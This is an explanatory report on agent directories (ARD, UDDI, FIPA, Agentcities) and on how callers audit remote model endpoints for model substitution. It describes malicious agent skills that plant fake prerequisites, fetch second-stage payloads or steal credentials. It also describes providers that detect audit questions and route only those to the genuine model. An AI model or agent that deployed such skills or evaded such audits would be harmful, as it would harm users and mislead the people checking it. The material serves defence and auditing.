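Few companies had published a catalog by the end of July. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports that nine of 37,751 reachable domains had one, or about one in 4,200. The domains came from API Evangelist's own collection of companies that offer software interfaces. Four catalogs passed ARD's official test, and none met every requirement of both ARD and the catalog format it builds on. API Evangelist is connected to APIs.io, whose test of A2A cards seemed to use the wrong field names, but the four passes come from ARD's own tool.

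API Evangelist also queried four directories. ARD allows a directory to refer a caller to other directories, but every referral API Evangelist received led to another index run by the same operator. A caller would still have needed to know about each operator in advance.

These figures date from when the specification was about nine weeks old. Version 0.91, dated 26 August, has since moved the catalog to a new address, so the count may be out of date. ARD is still marked as a proposal, and API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* notes that it has no foundation or charter.

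### Open and closed lists

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* argues for open listing by pointing to the early web, when some companies sorted websites into categories by hand and couldn't keep up, while search engines could find new pages automatically. Similarly, an importer using an open directory might find a specialist that went into business last week.

Microsoft also acknowledges that whoever runs a discovery service controls what it returns. GitHub's agent finder, which is built on ARD, searches either GitHub's curated catalog or a company's private directory. The specification lets anyone publish an entry, but a directory doesn't have to show it.

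Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is much more restrictive. Companies use Entra to manage their employees' accounts, and Agent ID gives AI agents accounts there too. Agent Community groups it with tools for governance and auditing. With a list of this kind, the importer's agent would search only among agents that the firm had approved, so it would find the customs broker's agent only if an administrator had already admitted it. The administrator can set rules for access and disable the account of an agent that causes trouble.

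Google sells a similar service, Agent Registry, that lets a company restrict which outside services its agents contact and lock the versions of the tools they use. In June, Google promised to connect it to ARD in the coming months, so that a company could keep its own list and add selected entries from outside.

| System | Who may list an agent | Checks at listing | Later checks | Who can remove an entry | Status in late 2026 |
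|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNTCY directory | Any provider with access to a node | Record format; signature if the provider adds one | Hash and signature on download | Each node's administrator, for that node | Draft, with working software and a testbed |
| ANS | Providers that the registration authority accepts | Identity, legal entity and policy | Certificate at each lookup; periodic renewal | Registration authority | First draft expired; successor unfinished |
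| NANDA | Providers that register with the index or a connected directory | Signed index record | Credentials in AgentFacts | Index operator; an auditor can withdraw a credential | Research project |
| ARD | Any owner of a domain, if a directory collects the file | Match between domain and identifier | New visits by the directory; trust evidence checked by the caller | Provider, from its own file; directory, from its index | Proposal, with a few working directories |
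| Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators and those they authorise | The company's own approval | Access rules and logs | The company's administrators | Commercial product |

A cautious importer would probably start with a closed list, because the firm could run its 20-product test on the broker's agent before admitting it. The approval could go out of date, but a closed list makes it easier to determine what the calling agent can reach, because someone can count the entries.

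### How well a search picks out a suitable agent

In Rodriguez's scheme, each agent has a path that describes its ability, such as /workflow/approval/invoice, and the directory also files the agent under each broader category. A search for /workflow/approval therefore finds agents that approve invoices and agents that approve expenses. Each search also names the organisation that vouches for the agents, so a caller looking across several organisations has to run a separate search for each. Rodriguez tested the lookup over 10,000 simulated registrations.

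The results matched the simulation's answer key exactly. Broad searches returned 128 agents on average, and exact searches returned 39. But the simulation generated the answer key from the agents' labels, so the perfect score shows that the lookup found every agent with the right label, not that the labels were true. The simulation used no language model and didn't include choosing among the 39. If all of them claimed to classify customs goods, the importer's agent would still have to work out which could classify the cutting board.

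*I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider so agents* reports a small test on a real directory, which failed at an earlier stage. The developer had published nine catalog entries for 0xinsider, a service with data on prediction markets. On 23 September 2026, he queried the directory, which is run by ora.ai, and it didn't return the service. A search for the name did find it, but only in entries that ora.ai had written. The test covered one service and one directory, so it can't establish an error rate.

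Neither test measures how often a language model picks a suitable remote agent from a long list. To measure that, experimenters would need a directory of agents whose accuracy they had already tested on the same task, including some with good descriptions but poor results.

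## Earlier public directories: UDDI and FIPA

The idea that an importer's software could search a public directory for a customs broker is more than 25 years old. In 2000, Microsoft, IBM and Ariba, a company that sold software for online trade between businesses, announced such a directory, called UDDI. Around the same time, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit in Geneva, was writing standards for directories of software agents. Without a language model, a program could use only the kinds of directory entry that a programmer had prepared it to handle.

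### The plan for UDDI

UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) was a standard for listing web services, which are programs that other programs can call over a network. Companies had begun to connect their ordering and delivery systems over the internet, but they often had to work out a new connection for each trading partner. On 6 September 2000, 36 companies, including Dell, SAP and Merrill Lynch, backed a shared public registry to solve this problem. In their joint announcement, reproduced in Cover Pages' *Industry Leaders Join to Accelerate Business Integration and Commerce On the Internet* (2000), they promised "dynamic, automated integration of all e-commerce transactions" and a way to connect with millions of businesses.

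Microsoft's *UDDI* (2000), a feature published the same day, compared the registry to a telephone book. The white pages would list names and addresses, and the yellow pages would sort companies by line of business. New "green pages" would give machine-readable instructions for trading with each company. A buyer's purchasing program could then connect to a seller's order system and complete a transaction without human intervention. One supporter imagined that a tiny firm in a French village would come up in a search as readily as a multinational. Another, Keith Teare of RealNames, said the registry would need a neutral third party to establish "trusted identity". RealNames sold identity services, so Teare had a commercial interest in saying this.

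### What a UDDI record contained

In December 2000, Lovett looked up the record of his employer, Microsoft, and followed it level by level (*UDDI*, 2000). The last column below shows what the same record might look like for the customs broker.

| Level | What it holds | Microsoft's record | The customs broker's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Name and description | Microsoft Corporation, with nine services | Example Customs Brokers |
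| Service | One thing the business offers | UDDI Web Services | Tariff classification |
| Binding | An address for calling the service | Four addresses, two of them for a test version | One address for classification requests |
| Technical type (tModel) | An identifier for the interface at that address | The identifier of UDDI's search interface | The identifier of an interface for customs requests |

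An interface here means the set of requests a service accepts and the format of its replies. Lovett searched for every business that offered UDDI's search interface and got Microsoft and IBM. Ariba ran the same kind of service, but the search didn't return it because the technical details in its record didn't seem to be available yet. He also found that the data was "a bit out of sync" and that Ariba's server was strict about requests. For example, it required capital letters in "UTF-8".

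The technical type would have let the importer automate its search. A programmer could write software for one customs interface, and the software could search for that interface's identifier and call any broker in the results. But the identifier is an arbitrary string, so the search would miss a broker with better staff and a different interface. The importer's software also couldn't have read that broker's description to work out how to call it.

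Many people were asking what to do after finding a company in the registry, and Lovett offered two answers. Their programs might already support some common business protocols and could look for companies that supported them too. Or they might use UDDI only to find new services from partners they already trusted, and would probably have other ways to set up the connection.

### Five years of public listings

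IBM and Microsoft opened the public UDDI registry in 2001, each hosting an identical copy. eWeek's *Web Services Registry Open for Business* reports that Ariba dropped its plan to host a third copy and said it would recruit companies to list their services instead. Toufic Boubez, a co-author of the specification, told eWeek that "the true value" would come once industry groups ran private registries for select partners.

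Development of UDDI passed to OASIS, a standards consortium, in 2002. That September, an analyst named Narsu predicted that wide use would take about eight years and that companies would begin with internal registries (Migliore, 2002, *Enterprises Not Ready for UDDI*). By March 2004 the public registry had four operators: IBM, Microsoft, NTT and SAP. In *Production UDDI?*, on the OASIS mailing list, a member of OASIS's group for promoting UDDI credited them with keeping the registry running but warned that its data "cannot be trusted". The member wrote that many people had published test entries while learning to use web services.

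The closure in December 2005 surprised some insiders. Matthew Dovey, listed as a contributor in *UDDI Version 3.0.2 Specification* (Clement, Hately and colleagues, 2004), tried to open an account at Microsoft's site but never received the verification e-mail. When he asked the OASIS committee whether the registry was dead, Rogers replied with a link to Microsoft's page about the shutdown (*Is the UBR dead?*, 2005). Another member objected on the OASIS mailing list that the specification itself referred to the public registry, and that companies would find it harder to share entries without it.

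The operators stopped accepting entries on 12 January 2006. Some public UDDI sites may have continued after that date. Munter (2005), of Intel, understood from the companies' e-mails that SAP would keep its site running, although the official notice named SAP as one of the three companies closing the registry.

### Whether the registry had succeeded

*UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* (Hately, 2005) gives the operators' account. Hately, who worked at IBM and was the registry's acting managing director, told the committee in this notice that the registry's primary goal was to prove in public that the specification was robust and that different companies' versions of it worked together. The operators considered this goal "met and far exceeded". The registry had run for five years and managed over 50,000 entries, and several software makers had built UDDI into their products.

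In *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued* (2005), the blogger Stefan Tilkov endorsed a fellow critic's description of this as "pure revisionist history". In *Is UDDI a failure?* (2004), he had called the public registry a failure but defended UDDI inside companies and among trusted partners. He had abandoned that defence by *UDDI R.I.P.* (2010), where he wrote that the public registry had only ever contained practice examples and other junk.

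The announcement of 2000 mostly supports the critics. It promised that the three companies' sites would work together, but as one feature of a service that would connect businesses worldwide. An IBM executive also expected the registry to become an important part of the internet's infrastructure. The 50,000 entries don't help the operators' case, because the notice doesn't give the number that led to a working service. Tilkov also exaggerates, since Lovett had found a real service in the registry in 2000, although it was the registry's own interface.

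A Microsoft employee gave a more useful explanation in a blog post, *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry*. The employee agreed that the companies' sites had worked together, but wrote that the registry had no direct funding, anyone could publish in it, and nobody checked quality or removed dead entries. The employee called this a tragedy of the commons, in which a shared resource decays because nobody has enough reason to look after it. On this account, both sides are partly right, because the registry could pass a test of software compatibility and still be a poor place to look for a supplier. The employee was defending UDDI as a product at the time, which makes the admission about its data more credible. The employee guessed that future public registries would charge a fee and guarantee the quality of their listings.

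UDDI lasted longer inside companies. The insurer The Hartford and the brokerage Charles Schwab presented their internal registries at a conference in 2004, according to *Diff for Milestones* (2006), a page on OASIS's UDDI site. But OASIS's UDDI committee closed in 2008, and InfoQ (2008) noted that UDDI didn't seem to be gaining users as fast as registries in general. Tilkov blamed the specification, which took 420 pages to describe what he thought should be a very simple interface. Narsu's eight years ended in 2010, the year of Tilkov's obituary for UDDI. In the early 2020s, maintainers of an open-source version at the Apache Software Foundation reported "a general lack of interest in the protocol".

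### What a crawler found in 2007

*Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (Al-Masri and Mahmoud, 2008) measured the state of public web services after the main registry had closed. Its crawler looked for files written in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL), which list a service's operations, the messages it accepts and its address. The crawler collected entries from UDDI registries that were still accessible, including those at Microsoft, SAP and the National Biological Information Infrastructure, and queried the search engines Google, Yahoo, AlltheWeb and Baidu.

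The first pass produced 7,591 possible files. Al-Masri and Mahmoud filtered out inaccurate results, which left 5,077 unique references. One program then tested whether each link worked, and a second opened the file to check that it was a valid service description rather than, for example, a web page with the same file ending.

| | UDDI registries | Search engines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique references | 1,405 | 3,672 | 5,077 |
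| Working link | 661 (47%) | 3,372 (92%) | 4,033 (79%) |
| Valid service description | 242 (17%) | 2,942 (80%) | 3,184 (63%) |

The paper's headline figure of 63% active services combines results from registries and search engines, which differed greatly. Fewer than one in five references from the registries led to a valid description, compared with four in five from the search engines. Of the 744 dead links in the registries, 231 led to missing pages, 174 were not valid addresses, and 254 failed because of server errors that may have been temporary. Even if all 254 had later worked, only 65% of the registries' services would have been active, compared with 92% of the search engines'.

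Al-Masri and Mahmoud attribute the gap mainly to maintenance. Search engines revisit pages and drop dead links, whereas UDDI had no way to check an address, at registration or later. Many registry entries also seemed to be tests.

These figures don't measure how many of the original 50,000 entries worked, because the crawl dates from October 2007, 21 months after the closure. Some of the "active" services may not have worked either, since a service passed if it had a valid description file, and the crawler didn't call it to check. But the second program also removed duplicates, so some of the rejected files may have been good copies of others.

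### FIPA's directory facilitator

FIPA designed its directories for agents, which it expected to negotiate, exchange messages and offer each other services. FIPA (2001) specifies an agent platform, the environment in which agents run, with two directories. The agent management system is the white pages. Every agent must register there to get a valid identifier, and the system can also suspend or terminate agents. The directory facilitator is the yellow pages, where agents advertise what they do.

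An agent can register an entry with the facilitator, modify it, remove it or search for other entries. The customs broker's entry might look like this:

```
(df-agent-description
  :name (agent-identifier
    :name customs-agent@broker.example)
  :services (set
    (service-description
      :name classify-household-goods
      :type tariff-classification
      :ownership Example-Customs-Brokers))
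  :protocol (set FIPA-Request)
  :language (set FIPA-SL0))
```

Because FIPA separates listing agents from controlling them, a platform can run several directory facilitators for different purposes while a single authority controls the agents. The separation also leaves a facilitator with no power over the agents it lists. FIPA describes the facilitator as a "trusted, benign custodian" that must strive to keep its list accurate but can't guarantee the accuracy of any entry. An agent may refuse a request for a service it advertises, as a remote agent can under A2A.

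To search, the importer's agent would send the facilitator a partly completed entry as a template, and the facilitator would return every entry that contains the same values. A single value, such as the service type, must match exactly, so a search for "customs-coding" would miss the broker's "tariff-classification". An entry can name an ontology, an agreed vocabulary for a subject, which would help if both sides used the same one. Somebody would still have to write an ontology for customs and persuade brokers to adopt it. Ontology names can also be written inconsistently. One of FIPA's own examples capitalises the name of a traffic-surveillance vocabulary in one place but not in another, and a strict comparison would treat the two as different.

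Facilitators can also register with each other to form a federation. A facilitator searches its own entries first, then passes the query on to others if the caller allows it. The caller can limit the number of results and how far the query travels. An importer would therefore need to know only one facilitator to search the entries of many.

In *A Hybrid Approach for Directory Facilitators in a FIPA Multi-agent Platform*, Martin and García compared ways of arranging directory facilitators. A single facilitator is simple but can become a bottleneck. With one on every machine, each must keep polling all the others for updates, and the traffic grows with their number. They proposed letting the agent management system add facilitators as the load increased. This would make searches faster, but facilitators would still not be responsible for the accuracy of the entries.

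### The Agentcities network

FIPA's directories had a public trial in Agentcities, a research network partly funded by the European Commission. It started in October 2001 with platforms in 14 cities, and its organisers hoped that agents on it would eventually trade with each other without constant human involvement. *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, by Willmott, Dale and colleagues, described the network six months later, when it had grown to 41 platforms in 21 countries, and called it the largest agent environment yet deployed.

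The network had three central directories, for platforms, agents and services. People registered platforms through a website, and the platform directory regularly sent each platform a short message to check that it was still running. The other two directories collected their entries from the platforms that answered. UDDI's public registry never did this much checking. The original 14 platforms had been up about three-quarters of the time on average, so without the check, callers would often have tried to reach agents on a platform that was down. The check covered only the platform, so an agent could have stopped working while its platform still answered.

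Willmott and colleagues also found faults in the facilitator. It indexed entries by agent rather than by service, most fields were optional, and it couldn't hold a structured description of what a service did. Federated facilitators passed on queries without sharing their entries, which kept results current but could make searches slow. The three central directories were a single point of failure. Willmott and colleagues listed identity, reputation and trust among the unsolved problems, and didn't yet know how to connect an agent's identity to human legal systems.

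They acknowledged that nobody had seriously tested the network with substantial applications. Agentcities was therefore evidence that independent organisations could keep a shared agent directory running for half a year, but not that companies would find suppliers in it. The documentation of JADE, a toolkit for building agents to FIPA's standards, still describes a standard directory facilitator that developers can run on their own platforms.

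### Why the directories declined, and what language models change

The old descriptions specified the form of a request but not its meaning, and this is the obstacle that language models most plausibly remove. Dustdar and Treiber (2004), in *A View Based Survey on Web services Registries*, pointed out that people can choose a service from ordinary text, while a program needs explicit, structured data to compare services. A calling agent built on a language model can also work from ordinary text. It can recognise that "tariff classification" and "customs coding" are probably the same job, and can often write a request to an unfamiliar interface after reading its documentation. However, it still needs documentation to read, and Al-Masri and Mahmoud found that most service descriptions had little or none. A description may also be false even if the model understands it.

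If calling agents can use services that no programmer prepared them for, a listing becomes more valuable to a provider, which may help with the shortage of real services. In 2001, a vendor of web services for the hospitality industry told eWeek there was no great need for a registry yet, and the OASIS member who distrusted UDDI's data described a chicken-and-egg problem inside companies. Staff wouldn't register their services without a company policy, and managers wouldn't impose a policy or pay for a registry without evidence that it was worth having. UDDI's public registry closed despite having over 50,000 entries, so a long list isn't evidence that listings have become more valuable to providers.

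Language models make stale entries less of a problem, because an agent that gets no answer can try the next candidate. The main remedies are simpler and predate language models. Agentcities polled its platforms, and in 2005 the developers of BioMOBY, another public registry, debated two options on the MOBY-l mailing list under the subject *lease versus agent for registry updating*. Entries could expire unless their owners renewed them, or a program could visit each service and remove dead entries. Jimenez (2026) uses expiry in a draft design for an agent directory. These methods only detect agents that have disappeared. They would miss a customs agent that still used last year's tariff schedule, because it would renew its entry on time and answer every check.

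Finding that agent would require testing its work, and the old registry had no money even for simpler checks. A language model could do some of this work, such as running the importer's 20-product test on each listed customs agent, but somebody would still have to pay for the calls, collect the correct answers and repeat the test whenever a provider changed its agent. Language models also make it easier to write a convincing listing, so a directory has more to check. Empty listings have already turned up in registries built on ERC-8004, a recent standard for agents. The funding problem remains unless providers or callers pay the directory for the checks, as the Microsoft employee expected.

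Search engines are a weaker explanation for UDDI's closure than the 2007 figures suggest. In October 2006, nine months after the main registry closed, Al-Masri and Mahmoud's crawler still found more services through UDDI registries (1,248) than through search engines (951). Search engines overtook the registries only during the following year, so if they took over the registries' job, by this measure they did so after the public registry had failed. Language models make search a stronger substitute for a directory, since a calling agent with web search can read a broker's own website. A new public directory would have to offer something search doesn't, such as tested results.

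Companies also settled trust through contracts, outside any directory. When the registry opened in 2001, Nico Potgieter, the chief information officer of a corporate training company, told eWeek that it was convenient for the data but that the business side "complicates matters significantly". Dustdar and Treiber describe a company that stays with its usual supplier even though a direct competitor offers a better and cheaper service. A reader commenting on Tilkov's obituary for UDDI wrote that companies couldn't switch providers that dynamically anyway.

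Most of this still applies with language models. The importer's agent could find a new broker and summarise its terms in seconds, but someone at the firm would still have to decide whether to accept those terms, including who pays if the cutting board's code is wrong. The importer could more easily do without a contract when little is at stake, such as when converting a file for a tenth of a cent.

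## What the caller cannot inspect: tests of remote model endpoints

The importer's contract with the customs broker could name the model to be used and forbid the broker to keep product data. But to check whether the broker complies, the importer can do little more than send tasks and study the answers. Researchers have measured how much this reveals, mainly by testing a simpler kind of service that sells access to a named language model.

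### Eight things a caller might want to check

The firm may be able to read a part of the service, test it by running tasks, or prevent it from changing. Otherwise, the firm must rely on what someone says about that part.

| | Installed skill | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read, test, freeze | Test, through the results |
| Instructions | Read, test, freeze | Test, through the results |
| Model | Test; freeze only if the firm runs its own copy | Told, if at all; hard to test |
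| Tools | Read which ones the skill uses; freeze the local ones | Told, if at all |
| Version | Freeze, by keeping the folder | Told, by a number on the card |
| Data kept | Read on the firm's own machines; told by the company that supplies the model | Told |
| Sub-delegation | Read, in the skill's files and the agent's log | Told, if at all |
| Location | Read for the files; told for a rented model | Told |

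The two routes differ least in how well the caller can verify the model. An importer that rents a model to run its skill must also trust the provider to serve the model it ordered, but it at least knows which model that was. A standard agent card has no field for the model, so the broker may never have made a claim about it that anyone could check.

No test of the answers can show what data a provider keeps. The broker could return 200 correct codes and store the product table for years. The importer could leave out supplier names and prices, and could also add an invented product to the table and watch for it elsewhere. If the product turned up in a competitor's hands, the importer would know the data had leaked, but its absence wouldn't prove that the broker had deleted the data.

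### Harmful skills in public collections

Being able to read a skill doesn't make it safe. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 published skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. The true number could be higher, because this count includes only confirmed cases. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity, using templates that impersonated known brands. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

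A scan of the skill's folder can miss harmful code that is downloaded later. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found that 607 told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can also tell the agent to download a second, openly malicious one. Freezing the folder doesn't help if the skill fetches its harmful code from somewhere else.

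A skill also runs with the caller's own access. In early 2026, investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve publisher accounts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), these skills installed programs that stole passwords saved in browsers, keys for logging in to other machines, and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

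A dishonest customs broker would start with much less access than a bad skill, because the broker's agent receives only what the importer's agent sends. It can't open the importer's browser and copy the passwords, although the broker could use its replies to try to manipulate the importer's agent. The importer can examine a skill more closely than a remote agent, but a bad skill can do more damage.

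### How to test a model on someone else's server

A model endpoint is an address to which a program sends text to get a model's reply. The customer orders a model by name, but the provider decides what runs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that a provider might substitute a smaller model, or a quantized one whose numbers are stored less precisely to save memory, because either costs less to run. They add that a provider might also redirect requests to another model when the requested one is overloaded.

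A single reply is weak evidence, because models usually pick each word partly at random and answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of replies. They used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run as a reference. The test works like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as requests to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
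2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the endpoint.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character.
4. Add the average match within the reference set to the average match within the endpoint's set, and subtract twice the average match between the sets.
5. Find out how large a result chance alone would produce, for example by shuffling the two sets together, splitting them at random and repeating step 4 many times.

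Suppose two replies from the same source match in 20 positions on average. If a reference reply and an endpoint reply also match in 20 on average, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match in only 17, it is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. When random splits almost never give a result as high as 6, the endpoint is probably producing different text from the reference model.

In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to text so software can recognise it later. The test caught every complete swap between model families, but only about three-quarters of some swaps between Llama models.

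### What audits of real endpoints found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine companies and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of its Llama models differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

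The test detects any change in the text, including the effects of quantization, a watermark or a faulty setting, so the 11 flags don't prove 11 substitutions. Some of these changes may be harmless, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that would alter their models' output.

Three studies looked at other parts of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them. It found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them closely. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested relays, which are services that pass a customer's requests on to models elsewhere. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested companies that sell access to open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses which company handles each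 request.

| Study | Endpoints | What counts as a mismatch | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 at nine companies | Text differs statistically from Meta's model | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 at three unofficial resellers | Replies look more like another model's | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 on six relay platforms | Answers on obscure facts differ too often from the reference model's | 7 (25%) |
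| Parikh | 96 on OpenRouter | One-word answers fit another model better | 4 (4%) |

These percentages can't be combined into one rate of cheating. The sellers differ, and Zhang and colleagues chose a part of the market where most operators don't reveal who they are. In the relay study, two of the seven flagged endpoints were close to the threshold.

The number of mismatches also depends heavily on how a mismatch is defined. Parikh ran a second test on the same 96 endpoints, comparing each with other companies' versions of the same model. This flagged 22 endpoints, or 23%, including the original four. The other 18 still resembled the advertised model more than any other model. Such differences arose partly from whether the provider had turned on the model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer.

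### One confirmed substitution

Parikh's method uses 96 requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain". Most models give similar answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then calculated which model was most likely to have produced an endpoint's replies. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20.

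One endpoint advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates for similarity. When Parikh asked for its name, the model called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The bills provided further evidence, because models divide text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma's hosts, while Llama's hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21.

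The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't explain the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter had sent the endpoint four of ten calls that asked for Llama 4 Maverick without specifying a host. An agent that let OpenRouter choose the host could therefore have used two different models that day.

The other three mismatches are less clear. One fits the advertised model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which occurred on the service run by the model's developer, Mistral.

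### The right model can still do worse work

An importer who relies on an identity check can confirm a model's name and still get much worse answers than the official service gives. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. The fingerprint test, which matches a model's style of reply against known examples, identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The performance results don't reveal the cause of the drop.

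Providers can also set up the same model differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the amount of text a model accepts at once varies by host. A lower limit could make it impossible to check a product against a long tariff document.

A higher price isn't a reliable sign of quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found almost no correlation (+0.05) between price and accuracy among hosts of the same model, although prices differed by up to 8.8 times. Price was more informative within a single relay. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on seven platforms and flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the cheap tiers but only one of the expensive ones.

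The 20-product test is more useful to the importer than the name of the model, because it measures the work the firm is paying for.

### Why these tests are harder to use on agents

The endpoint tests work best when the service is supposed to be a bare model. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can check an endpoint with 250 short requests for less than five US cents, once a set of reference answers has been stored. But the paper acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a substituted model from the promised model with hidden instructions, added documents or tools. An honest customs agent has all of these, so it could fail even if it used the model the broker had promised.

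To measure how often tests wrongly flag honest endpoints, Fang and colleagues gave such endpoints different roles, such as customer support or medical triage, and added reference documents in some trials. Gao and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. Fang and colleagues' own test raised none and caught all 60 substitutions. It uses questions about obscure facts that the reference model always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Added instructions seem to change such answers less than they change writing style.

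This is the most promising test for agents, but a customs agent might refuse to answer questions about anything except customs. The tester also needs to know which model to use as the reference, and the broker's agent as a whole has no reference copy outside the broker's servers.

Token bills can sometimes reveal hidden instructions. Parikh asked Grok 4.7 for today's date and was billed for 1,247 input tokens, while the same question used 12 with GPT-4o. Someone had apparently added a long text before the question, but Parikh couldn't see it or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. A caller wouldn't have this clue if a remote agent charged a fixed price per task.

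### Providers that substitute only some of the time

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues simulated this by mixing replies from quantized and original models. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the mixture about as often as it would raise a false alarm. With smaller models, it rarely detected quantization even when every reply was affected. This result is much weaker than the one Gao and colleagues reported, so the test's success seems to depend heavily on the model and set-up.

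Newer methods do better. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, two rounds of questions caught 95% of cases once the provider used a substitute model for enough requests. The share needed ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, checks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. This is meant to distinguish occasional substitution, which leaves most replies normal and makes a few very strange, from an honest change of settings, which shifts all of them a little.

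All these methods are less reliable when the provider recognises the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot specially constructed questions and send only those to the genuine model. Parikh's questions are public, so a provider could also put an answer key in its hidden instructions or train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly, but has not tested this defence.

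### Sixty tasks without a failure

Suppose the importer sends the broker's agent 60 products whose correct codes it already knows, and the agent gets all 60 right. If the agent failed on 5% of such products, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The importer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

With no failures in *n* tasks, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

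| Tasks without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A perfect score on the importer's original 20-product test would therefore be consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. Even a perfect score on the 60-product trial would be consistent with ten wrong codes in an order of 200. With one failure in 60, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 7.7%.

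The calculation assumes that the trial products resemble the real ones, so trials with sixty plain wooden spoons would reveal little about a cutting board with a built-in scale.

It also assumes that the agent doesn't change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected three changes to a model hosted by Nebius between August and October 2025, and three changes to a model hosted by Fireworks between June and December. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often endpoints change.

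Finally, the agent must not recognise the trial. A first order containing 60 products with published rulings looks a lot like a test. The broker could send that order to its best model or its human staff, or look up the rulings. The importer could make the test harder to spot by hiding five known products in each order of 200. After twelve orders it would have 60 results, and a sudden run of errors might reveal that the agent had changed. But the agent could have changed several times by then, so the 60 results wouldn't establish the failure rate of any one version.

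The same formula applies to an installed skill, but its assumptions are easier to meet. The firm can freeze the folder, and the skill's author doesn't see the trial unless the skill contacts a server.

### Version commitments

The broker could promise to keep the model, instructions and tools fixed under each version number and to announce changes in advance. The promise would need an exception for the tariff schedule, which the importer wants the broker to update.

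Even without knowing which model the broker uses, the importer could partly check this promise by sending the same questions every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest using their test this way. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives because it uses inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output. The paper reports tests of the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

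These comparisons can detect a change, but the importer would have to rerun its product test to find out whether the new version is better. A broker that recognised the weekly questions could also keep the old model just to answer them. A written commitment is still useful, because without one the broker breaks no promise by changing its agent.

### Outside audits

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could examine things that the broker won't show its customers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for evaluators. The levels are meant for testing whether the most advanced models can do dangerous things, but similar levels would make sense for a customs agent, and the last column adapts them for that use.

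| Level | What a model's evaluator gets | What a customs agent's auditor might get |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, with minimal information | The ability to send trial products |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words, and substantial information | Logs, the model's name, and lists of tools and sub-delegates |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | The code, the instructions and a copy of the whole system to run |

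At AL1, the auditor has much the same problems as the importer, though it could spread the cost of a large trial over many customers. AL2 would help most with sub-delegation, since the auditor could see from the logs which products went to the chemicals specialist. AL2 would also make the model easier to identify. Cai and colleagues found that word probabilities give a much stronger signal than text alone, although the probabilities vary somewhat with hardware and software, and many providers don't release them.

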